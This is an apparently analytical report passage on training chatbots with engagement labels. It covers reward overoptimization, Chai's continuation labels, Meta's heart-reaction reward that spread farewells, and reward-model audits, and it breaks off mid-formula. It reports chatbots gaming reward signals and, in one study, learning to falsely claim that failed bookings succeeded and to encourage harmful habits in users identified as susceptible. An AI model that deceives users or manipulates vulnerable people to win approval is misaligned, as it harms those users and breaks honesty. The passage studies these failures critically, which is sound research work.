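Researchers had measured the more general problem earlier. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it with a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

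$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. Larger proxies gave a smaller $b$, so the gold score declined later and more gently. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Since that divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, if the score peaks at 100 drafts, it would take about 5 million drafts to lose all the gains. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its start, so losing all the gains seems a more realistic risk there.

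Gao and colleagues use answer length to explain why the gold score falls behind the proxy. Longer answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative, which wastes some of the optimization but doesn't by itself make answers worse. Alternatively, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond it, so a policy that keeps adding length leaves the range in which the reward model was accurate. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to this second kind of error. A harmful feature, such as a teaser that withholds useful information, could lower quality even within that range.

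Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models and models with a tighter limit on KL divergence relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-$N$ on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as $N$ grows.

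A developer would like to stop optimizing when true quality peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that, under best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. The paper states this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too strong. Suppose that only responses between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the reward score, or above the 99.9th, are good. The share of good responses is then 20% with one draft, 30% with three, 3% with 20 and 99% with 5,000, so quality changes direction twice. A single peak is a reasonable guess when quality and score have a simple relationship, but testing a few values of $n$ doesn't guarantee it.

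The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, but how well it works depends on how often the reward contains very large errors. According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, relaxing the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains if these errors are rare enough. If they are more common, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no better than the base policy. Very large errors seemed to be rare enough in the reward models they measured. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, that limits the influence of extreme scores.

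Neither result offers much reassurance about teaser endings. The concern is a modest bonus for something the policy can easily do, not unlimited reward, since an engagement score that is a probability can't exceed 1. If 10% of base responses have a teaser ending, a policy that always uses one and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of only $\log 10$, or 2.3, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. Gao and colleagues also make the general point that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence.

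More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget. A developer should therefore raise the budget only with the logarithm of the data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and measured the best gold score with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but both fitted far better than $\sqrt{M}$, at 80.3%. If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40%.

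The pattern largely held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels. But confounding, unlike random noise, doesn't average out as the developer collects more logs. Collecting new labels between rounds of training, a common remedy, may not help much either. Gao and colleagues calculate that it reduces the losses from extrapolation, but not those from noise or from features that merely correlate with quality.

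## Labels based on conversation length, and the penalty for finishing the task

A developer can usually check whether a feature causes engagement by adding it to some responses at random. With labels based on conversation length, a feature can pass this check and still make responses worse. Leaving a problem half solved, for example, causes many users to send another message. The reward model correctly predicts that message, so a chatbot that optimizes for its score will leave more problems half solved.

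### Dana's printer

Suppose Dana wants to print a notice to her landlord, but her laptop shows the printer as offline. A chatbot explains that printers often lose their connection when someone replaces a router, then tells her how to reconnect hers and what to try if that fails. She follows the steps, prints the notice and closes the app.

Now suppose the chatbot tells her to restart the printer, which doesn't help, and then to reinstall its driver, which doesn't help either. It asks whether she has changed her router. She has, and the fourth response explains how to reconnect the printer. The letter prints and she closes the app.

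The rule that Irvine and colleagues used at Chai counts the user messages that follow a response. In a conversation with $N$ responses, response $i$ has $N-i$ user messages after it, and its label is

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N - i \ge K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developer chooses the cut-off $K$. With $K=1$, a response gets a 1 if the user sends anything at all afterwards. With $K=2$, the user has to send two more messages. (The formula as printed gives response $N-K+1$ both labels, but the accompanying text makes the intended rule clear.)

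| Response | What it did for Dana | Label, $K=1$ | Label, $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer, given at once | Fixed the printer | 0 | 0 |
| Restart the printer | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Reinstall the driver | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Question about the router | Found the cause | 1 | 0 |
| How to reconnect the printer | Fixed the printer | 0 | 0 |

Both responses that fixed the printer get a 0, and both useless suggestions get a 1. A higher cut-off makes these labels worse, because the question that found the cause then also gets a 0 for coming so close to the solution. In any conversation with $N \geq K$ responses, exactly $K$ get a 0, so the average label is $1 - K/N$ whatever the responses contain. With $K=1$, the average is 0 for a conversation that one response settles and 0.975 for one with forty responses.

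The rule also gives the same 0 whether a user leaves with a printed letter or gives up in disgust. The label depends partly on whether users say thank you. If Dana had written "thanks!" before leaving, the fix would have got a 1 and the chatbot's "you're welcome" would have got the 0.

Suppose a developer gives the complete answer to 100 people chosen at random and the advice to restart the printer to another 100. The complete answer solves the problem for 80 people, of whom 10 write back to say thanks. Of the 20 people it doesn't help, 15 write back for more help and 5 give up. The advice to restart solves the problem for 30 people, of whom 4 write back to say thanks. Of the 70 people it doesn't help, 50 write back for more help and 20 give up. A reward model trained to predict whether people reply would learn to score the complete answer at 0.25 and the advice to restart at 0.54.

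Users were randomly assigned to the answers, so the comparison is not confounded. Leaving the answer unfinished does cause users to send more messages, so it is a spurious feature only if the developer's goal is to get users' printers working.

### Chai's test of continuation and retry labels

The example of Dana's printer doesn't apply well to an app like Chai, where someone chatting with a fictional character has no task to finish. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot's responses captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Their study is the main public account of a reward model trained on whether users continue the conversation.

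The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The team had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data made it bland. The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older language model, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They learned from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot response. For each response, the data included how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user pressed the button to regenerate it, and any star rating. The app then chose each response by best-of-4, generating four candidates and sending the one the reward model scored highest.

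Most of the tests compared conversation length over about twelve hours between users with and without the reward model. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length, which reached about 50% with 24 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. With 12 million examples, a model trained on the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.9%. A model trained on the retry label, which is 0 if the user asked for a new attempt and 1 otherwise, lengthened them by 20.6%. Choosing among 8 drafts instead of 4 added a further 6.9%.

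When the team deliberately delayed Chai's responses by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A longer conversation can therefore mean that the app has improved.

The team then compared three small reward models over thirty days, giving each one its own group of new users. The team's retention tests used at least 10,000 new users per group. One model predicted whether the user would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the response without a retry, and the third predicted whether both would happen. The figures below are changes relative to a fourth group, which had no reward model.

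| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

If 100 of every 1,000 users without a reward model were still active on day 30, about 112 would have been active with the continuation model, 125 with the retry model and 130 with the combined model. The paper gives only relative changes, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

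The continuation model lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. A company choosing between these models by conversation length would have picked it and given up more than half of the combined model's retention gain. Chai's usual procedure carried this risk because it tested a new reward model for retention only if the model beat the previous best on conversation length. If the team had tested the continuation model first, this rule would have eliminated the retry model before its retention test.

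The gap between the continuation and retry models is 12.6 points. The paper doesn't specify whether its margins are standard errors or wider intervals, but even if they are standard errors, the gap is at least twice its own standard error. The 5.6-point gap between the retry and combined models could easily be chance. The results therefore support ranking the continuation model last, but they don't show that the combination beats the retry label alone.

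They also don't show that a continuation label drives people away, since retention rose by 12.1% with it. A company that cares about total messages could rank the models differently. If the remaining users started as many conversations as before, and those conversations lengthened by the average amount, message traffic on day 30 would be about 39% higher with the continuation model, 29% higher with the retry model and 52% higher with the combined model.

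It is unclear why the retry label kept more people. It records a user's rejection of a response, so it may teach the reward model to screen out bad responses, which could matter more to people than extra excitement. The experiments with star ratings fit this explanation. Models trained to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by 9–10%, while a model trained to pick out four-star responses had no clear effect. But the continuation model reduced retries slightly more than the retry model did, so fewer retries alone can't explain the difference in retention.

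On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can dominate an average, the team averaged only conversations with at most 100 messages. A conversation that grows from 95 messages to 105 therefore drops out of the average and can lower it. Prolonging conversations that already have more than 100 messages doesn't change the average, though the risk of harm to the user is probably greatest in the longest conversations. Chai also limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so longer conversations may have helped to sell subscriptions.

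Another reason for caution is that the company studied its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that its method works. Chai is an entertainment app, and GPT-J was small even in 2023 and is now very old. The paper contains unfilled placeholders, including one where the gain from raising $K$ to 2 should be. Irvine and colleagues don't report how the selected responses differed from the others. The continuation model may have favoured questions, cliffhangers, flirtation or simply better writing.

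### What a reply label selected at Meta

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examined responses selected using a similar label. The researchers used public logs of 3.1 million responses from BlenderBot, Meta's online chatbot, dated August 2022 to January 2023. One reward model learned to predict whether the user would reply, which is Chai's continuation label with $K=1$. Others predicted whether the reply would be long, positive or joyful. For each label, the researchers generated 20 drafts of each response with a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, kept the highest-scoring one, and had a language model check 200 of the selected responses for particular behaviours.

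With the reply label, the share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, the largest share for any label. Unfriendly responses rose from 9% to 12.5%, and off-topic ones from 11.5% to 16%. Pang and colleagues suggest that the model may provoke people into replying again. In 100 comparisons, crowdworkers chose the selected response 32 times and the ordinary one 33 times, and called the rest ties.

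These samples are small. Controversial responses rose from 34 to 49 out of 200, which is suggestive, and unfriendly ones rose from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance. The share of responses that sought information, mostly by asking a question, also rose, from 32.5% to 47.5%. But it reached 43% when the team picked the draft to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability, so most of that increase may have little to do with replies. Controversial responses didn't become more common under that method, so the reply label is a more likely cause of their increase.

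When the label was 1 only if the user's next message was joyful and at least five words long, controversial responses fell to 8.5% and crowdworkers preferred the selected responses. A label for replies of at least 20 words produced the largest gain in preference, 12 points, but also led to as many unfriendly responses as the plain reply label. So a label can improve the average response and still make an undesirable kind more common.

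Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send. Their best model was right 58.7% of the time on a test where guessing would be right half the time, and they judged this too weak to use. A single response gives little evidence of whether a user will send ten more messages or return next week.

### The bug that raised Bing's numbers

Search companies had the same problem years earlier. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Kohavi, Deng and colleagues describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Bing's executives had share of all searches and revenue per search among their top goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

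According to the team, people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more relevant compared with the results. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these measures were the right ones, Microsoft should make its results worse on purpose. They expect that users would eventually move to a competitor, but their account of the bug gives no figures for that loss.

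To find a better measure, they split the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{distinct queries}}{\text{session}}$$

An A/B test can't measure the effect on the number of users, because the design fixes how many people see each version. Kohavi and colleagues recommend trying to increase sessions per user, because satisfied people come back more often. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session should fall, but only if people complete their tasks, because the number also falls when people give up.

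The continuation label mostly raised conversation length on Chai, which corresponds to queries per session, the quantity Bing's team wanted to reduce. The retry label mostly raised retention, a rough counterpart of sessions per user, which they wanted to increase. The analogy is imperfect because an extra message to a fictional character can be enjoyable in itself, while an extra search seldom is. Neither measure captures whether people are glad afterwards that they talked for longer. The analogy fits much better for assistants like ChatGPT, which many people use the way Dana used hers.

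### Long conversations with assistants

In a pilot study, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (*MonitrLLM*, 2026) compared conversation length with what users said they had achieved. They asked college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submit conversations, each with a note on its purpose and how it had gone. The analysis covers 194 conversations from 25 students. Two researchers counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's note or rating indicated that it had not met the student's goal.

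Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, and successful ones 3.12. The gap remained when the team capped the count at 10, 15 or 20 messages to limit the influence of a few very long conversations. Students reported failure in 12% of conversations with a single user message and in 30% of those with follow-ups.

Those percentages imply that 66 of the 75 conversations with a single message succeeded. If a reward model were trained on replies, the only response in each of those 66 would be labeled 0, while at least one response in each of the 36 failed conversations with follow-ups would be labeled 1. One student stopped in the middle of a long coding problem because more troubleshooting was too much work, and the reply label would count every response but the last in that conversation as a success.

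Most of the longer conversations, about 83 of 119, also succeeded. Writing and editing conversations had the highest average number of messages, 5.88, probably as much because people were revising drafts as because the chatbot misunderstood them. Hard tasks may also take longer and fail more often. Coding conversations averaged 5.32 messages and failed 32% of the time, while requests for planning and advice averaged 2.81 messages and failed 11.5% of the time. The pilot can't separate these explanations, and its students, all from one university, chose which conversations to submit. Its results still make it hard to treat a long conversation as a sign of satisfaction.

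A short conversation does not show that the chatbot did its job. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated customer complaints and found that neither more messages nor longer responses necessarily meant more progress towards a resolution. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to have longer conversations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-32B. One common failure was settling on compensation too early and closing the complaint. Rewarding short conversations instead of long ones would encourage that behaviour.

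### Developers' statements about time spent

The largest developers say they don't aim for long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, it announced plans to test advertisements below ChatGPT's answers and wrote in the accompanying principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to Fortune (2026), the company also said ads would not influence the answers.

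Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that the incentive can arise even if ads never affect an answer. Ads beside a conversation give a company a reason to get people to spend more time and return more often, but the most useful conversation might be a short one that needs no follow-up. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why its chatbot, Claude, will stay free of ads. The company earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument is also good marketing, but Bing's 30% rise in revenue supports it.

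These are companies' descriptions of their own aims, and a promise about time spent doesn't specify which user behaviour goes into the reward models. Time spent also differs from the number of messages, since a teaser ending can draw another message in a few seconds. With ads below the answers, each additional answer gives the company another place to show an ad.

OpenAI's stated test, whether people leave having done what they came for, is a better target than either, but much harder to turn into a label. When Dana's letter prints, she stops writing, and the log looks the same as if she had given up. Ojewale and colleagues could distinguish the two cases only because they asked the users.

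## Training on emoji reactions and on simulated users' approval

A heart reaction is clearer evidence than the end of a conversation, because a user who picks the heart liked something about the response. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on hearts and tested it on real users. The retrained chatbot received more hearts, but it also said goodbye more often, sometimes to people who weren't leaving.

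### Choosing hearts and learning to predict them

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was frequent enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they ran a regression predicting which new users would still be active on days 8 to 14, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts each user sent on the first day. Users whose first-day share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

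Users give hearts to about one response in a thousand, so the team oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of the one million training examples. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, and the response. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict whether the response had received a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model ranked a response with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

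Two checks gave reassuring results. The scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with response length, so the reward model didn't simply favour long answers. The team also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. But Meta hadn't optimized any of those versions for hearts, so the second check shows only that the score is a good forecast for chatbots that weren't trained to raise it. Forecasting is much harder for a chatbot that was, as the next one would be.

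The team already knew that the reward model gave low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. The refusals scored low because people seldom heart a refusal, and filtering the data barely helped. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### The live test

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In each round the model generated four drafts, and Meta used the reward models to pick one and trained on it, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

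| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, against weight 0 | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Closing questions, against weight 0 | | about half | about half |
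| Response length, against weight 0 | | +1% | −2% |

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people already gave the most hearts.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model that learns from comparisons has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged and shrink the 16% to about 2%. The difference between two scores is more meaningful, since it estimates the log-odds that annotators would prefer one response to the other. If the team reported the scores on their original scale, the gap of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the response from the version without hearts about 56% of the time, and the gap of 0.07 means they would choose it about 52% of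 the time. If so, the heart reward made the typical answer somewhat less helpful, but not drastically so. Nobody asked the users in the live test how helpful they found the answers.

### Where "bye" came from

People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message. The reward model learned this association and scored farewells highly. Optimization then made farewells more common, as Shapira and colleagues would predict for any behaviour that correlates with higher scores.

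In one exchange, a user typed gibberish several times and the version with the 0.3 weight said goodbye after each message. Another user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and the retrained chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. Han and colleagues found no such repetition in the version with the 0.1 weight and recorded it as free of visible reward hacking, although its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Reading examples for obvious absurdities can evidently miss a change of this size.

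A farewell in these places is almost certainly a spurious feature, even for a company that wants only hearts. The user's decision to leave prompts both the goodbye and the heart, and saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello doesn't recreate that situation. But farewells explain little of the gain. Even if adding "bye" doubled a response's chance of a heart, the extra 2.1% of responses containing it would have raised the heart rate by only about 0.002 of the measured 0.028 percentage points. The other 93% or so must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. Banning the word would therefore keep nearly all the extra hearts, along with the other changes that produced them.

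The loss of closing questions also follows from the heart label. The model tends to ask a question while the user still wants something, and the user sends a heart once she has it. Chai's continuation label would instead encourage closing questions, because it would reward a question that draws a reply and give a final farewell a 0. A developer therefore can't predict which spurious features will spread without knowing which behaviour the label records.

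Asking fewer closing questions is not necessarily bad, since "How can I help you further?" adds little to most answers. In one of the published comparisons, though, a user says their day is going badly. The version without hearts expresses sympathy and asks what is wrong, while the retrained version offers encouragement and a list of resources. Which response is better probably depends on the person.

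### How solid the 9.7% and 28% are

Meta assigned users to versions, but the team's significance test treats every prompt as an independent trial. With a million prompts per version, the calculation assumes about 1,000 hearts for the version without the heart reward, 1,097 for the 0.1 weight and 1,280 for the 0.3 weight. Compared with the version without the heart reward, the p-value is 0.034 for the 0.1 weight and about 4 in a billion for the 0.3 weight.

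Prompts from one person aren't independent, because some people are fond of giving hearts. If only a small share of users give any, the variance of the total exceeds the assumed variance by roughly the factor

$$D = \frac{E[h^2]}{E[h]}$$

where $h$ is the number of hearts from a person who gives at least one. If each of these people gives exactly one heart, $D$ is 1 and the test is fine. If one in ten gives two, $D$ is 1.18, which moves the p-value for the 9.7% increase to 0.051. The increase at the lower weight is therefore weak evidence by itself.

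The 28% increase is more robust. It would stay significant at the 5% level until $D$ reached about 9, which would happen if everyone who gave hearts gave nine. A few heavy users could also raise $D$ that far, since it is 10.7 if one heart-giver in twenty gives 20 hearts and the rest give one each. Han and colleagues don't report hearts per user. Their arms may also have been larger than a million prompts, which would strengthen both results. The increase at the higher weight is probably real, because the reward model had predicted a large one, but the published range of about 19% to 37% is too narrow. Calculating the variance from each user's total would correct the range.

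### Why a correlation with retention doesn't validate hearts

Han and colleagues justify training on hearts partly by the correlation between hearts and retention, which they consider much harder to model directly. Their regression compares people who gave many hearts with people who gave few, but a developer needs to know whether changing the chatbot so that the same people give more hearts would make them more likely to stay. Enthusiasm is an obvious confounder, and adjusting for the number of first-day prompts removes only part of its effect.

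If Meta replaced the long press with a single tap, the number of hearts would rise, perhaps by far more than 28%, but users would have no better reason to return. Meta could not have told from the correlation in its old logs that hearts had stopped working as a measure.

The correlation is also so small that it gives almost no support to the idea that the heart reward would improve retention. The 8% applies to a difference of 10 percentage points in the rate of hearts, about a hundred times the average rate. The live test raised that rate by 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused retention exactly as the regression suggests, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%, turning a retention rate of 30% into 30.005%, a change too small for a test of this size to detect. Han and colleagues report no retention results from the live test.

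### Reaction labels in Meta's character chatbots

A second group at Meta decided against training directly on reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators' preferences were the main reward. The team also trained models to predict user behaviour, including thumbs up, hearts and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept only the thumbs-up and continuation models, and used them to help rank candidate responses for the training data.

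Nie and colleagues found that people usually give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good-night wishes are common, which is the pattern behind Meta's "bye". People also skip the thumbs up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so a model trained to predict thumbs up prefers a long answer over a clarifying question. The balance of positive and negative labels differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can predict the label from the kind of conversation without judging the response. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages. These biases fit the confounding that the causal graphs predict, but Nie and colleagues give no figures for them, and part of the work was a small-scale study.

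Their clearest failure was version 12. In a one-week A/B test, how regularly people used the product was flat (+0.05%), and how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. Reward models had preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic. Its use of emojis had also risen sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. These win rates seem to come from models of annotators' preferences, so the episode is better evidence of overoptimization in general than of a fault in engagement labels. Seven of the eight public versions did raise engagement, by as much as 19.4% among active users, but the published tests don't measure whether users were better off.

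Two smaller results show other ways a superficial trait can spread. Nie and colleagues first chose training prompts with low average reward scores, assuming these were difficult. Long conversations scored lower whatever their quality, so the method selected role-play and romantic prompts at four times their normal share. In the other experiment, they removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. Emojis per response still rose on average from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. That is plausible, but the reward model may also have favoured exuberant wording, which tends to come with emojis.

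### Replacing users with language models

Company-wide averages can hide how training on approval affects particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users because testing harmful chatbots on real users would be unethical and expensive.

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety, and placed it in four settings. A therapy chatbot talked to people who wanted to continue a harmful habit. A booking assistant's tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. An adviser answered people who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. The fourth chatbot discussed politics with people whose wording revealed their views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Language models then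 played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10. In every round, the team treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft. The adviser left out the drawbacks of risky choices. The political chatbot, which already agreed with users a good deal before training, came to endorse extreme positions. Simulated customers gave poor ratings when told the booking had failed, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk people out of the trip or keep asking for details. Training versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters produced similar results.

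The therapy setting assumed, implausibly, that everyone with a bad habit rewards a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues then divided the simulated patients into a susceptible group, who approved of encouragement, and a group who preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw notes on each patient's character, which described susceptible patients as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of patients were susceptible, the trained chatbot still encouraged their bad habits and gave the other patients appropriate advice.

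A short calculation explains why. Let $q$ be the probability that a patient is susceptible, given everything in the conversation so far. If a harmful response gains $a$ rating points with a susceptible patient and loses $b$ with anyone else, it raises the expected rating when

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $q$ has to exceed 50%. Harm aimed at everyone therefore fails badly when $q$ is 2%, but notes that identify the susceptible patients raise $q$ close to 1 for them and lower it close to 0 for the rest.

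The cue can be a spurious feature of the user, unrelated to vulnerability. In one variation, susceptible patients liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit this difference faster than it had learned to exploit descriptions of gullibility. In another, the opening situations were identical for both groups, so the chatbot could identify susceptible patients only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible patients and 20% of conversations with the others.

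These variations used a population in which half the patients were susceptible, so they don't show that a chatbot could identify a 2% minority from faint cues. If the rates of 75% and 20% held in a population of 1,000 with 20 susceptible patients, 15 of those patients and 196 of the others would receive harmful responses, and the low ratings from the 196 would discourage the behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the proportion of susceptible patients. The 2% result is therefore most relevant to chatbots that keep clear notes on their users, as products with a memory feature do.

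Standard tests would probably miss the problem. Even when every simulated user rewarded harm, scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change. When 2% of patients were susceptible, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Adding safety examples or filtering out harmful conversations helped only in some settings.

### How much simulated users can show

The experiments show that a chatbot optimized for approval can learn harmful ways to win it when such ways exist and the chatbot can somehow recognize the users they work on. They don't show how often either condition holds. The team chose settings where they expected trouble, made the booking tool fail every time, and had users who took the risky advice enjoy it and rate later messages more highly. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that manipulation can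 emerge, not estimate how common it is. Simulated approval was also the only training signal, except in the runs that mixed in safety data, whereas Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with humans and with simulated users. The chatbots were more sycophantic than the humans but less sycophantic than the simulated users, who flattered heavily from their first reply, kept escalating, and sought a relationship with the chatbot however it responded. An experiment that relies on such users could exaggerate how readily people reward flattery. It could also miss a dangerous feedback loop, because sycophancy between humans and chatbots reinforced itself, whereas chatbots became less sycophantic after a simulated user became more so. This matters less for the therapy setting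 of Williams and colleagues, where most tests lasted a single response.

A simulator can instead learn from real behaviour. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model that learned to predict how a person will react to an item on a platform, including the comment they might write, from histories of 150 earlier events. The team reduced 636 million events from 2.5 million users to 435,000 examples, and proposes using the trained simulator as a source of reward. The simulator predicts reactions to platform items, not to chatbot responses, but a developer could build a similar one from chat logs. The long histories should help it distinguish between kinds of users, but they can't remove every confounder, so it could still overestimate the effect of warmth.

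## Tests of which features reward models prefer

A developer can often find out what a reward model rewards before training a chatbot on it. Han and colleagues read the responses their heart model scored highest and found emotional, empathetic messages, many of them goodbyes. Farewells later became more common in the retrained chatbot's responses. Auditors can also relate scores or human choices to features they have measured, edit one feature to see whether the score changes, or use software to extract features from preference data. Nearly all published audits study preference comparisons or reward models trained on them, not engagement labels.

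### Reading the highest-scored responses

Reading a reward model's top-scoring responses requires no hypothesis, so it can reveal features that nobody expected. But these responses come from different conversations, so a high score may reflect the conversation rather than the response. One of Meta's top-scoring examples begins "You're welcome", so the user had probably just said thanks, and any polite reply might have scored well.

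A bonus that depends only on the conversation doesn't affect optimization. If a reward model adds $c(x)$ to the score of every response to the prompt $x$, best-of-N ranks the drafts in the same order, and the exponential weight becomes

$$e^{\beta (r + c)} = e^{\beta c}\, e^{\beta r}$$

The factor $e^{\beta c}$ is the same for every response to that prompt, so dividing by $Z$ cancels it. An auditor who wants to predict what a chatbot will do more often should therefore compare high- and low-scoring responses to the same prompt. This is especially important with engagement labels because they vary so much between conversations.

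*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an automated test. A language model receives groups of responses, each marked as higher- or lower-scored within its group, and must list flaws that only the higher-scored responses share and that make them worse for the reader. Each flaw must be specific enough for a judge to check on a single response, and an empty list is a valid answer. The test's weakness is that it depends on the language model's own preferences, so a model that prefers flattery may not report it as a flaw.

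### Relating choices to coded features

An auditor can also choose features in advance, measure them in every response and estimate how each one relates to the outcome. For comparisons, the usual tool is a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(w_0 + w_1 z + w_2 \ell)$$

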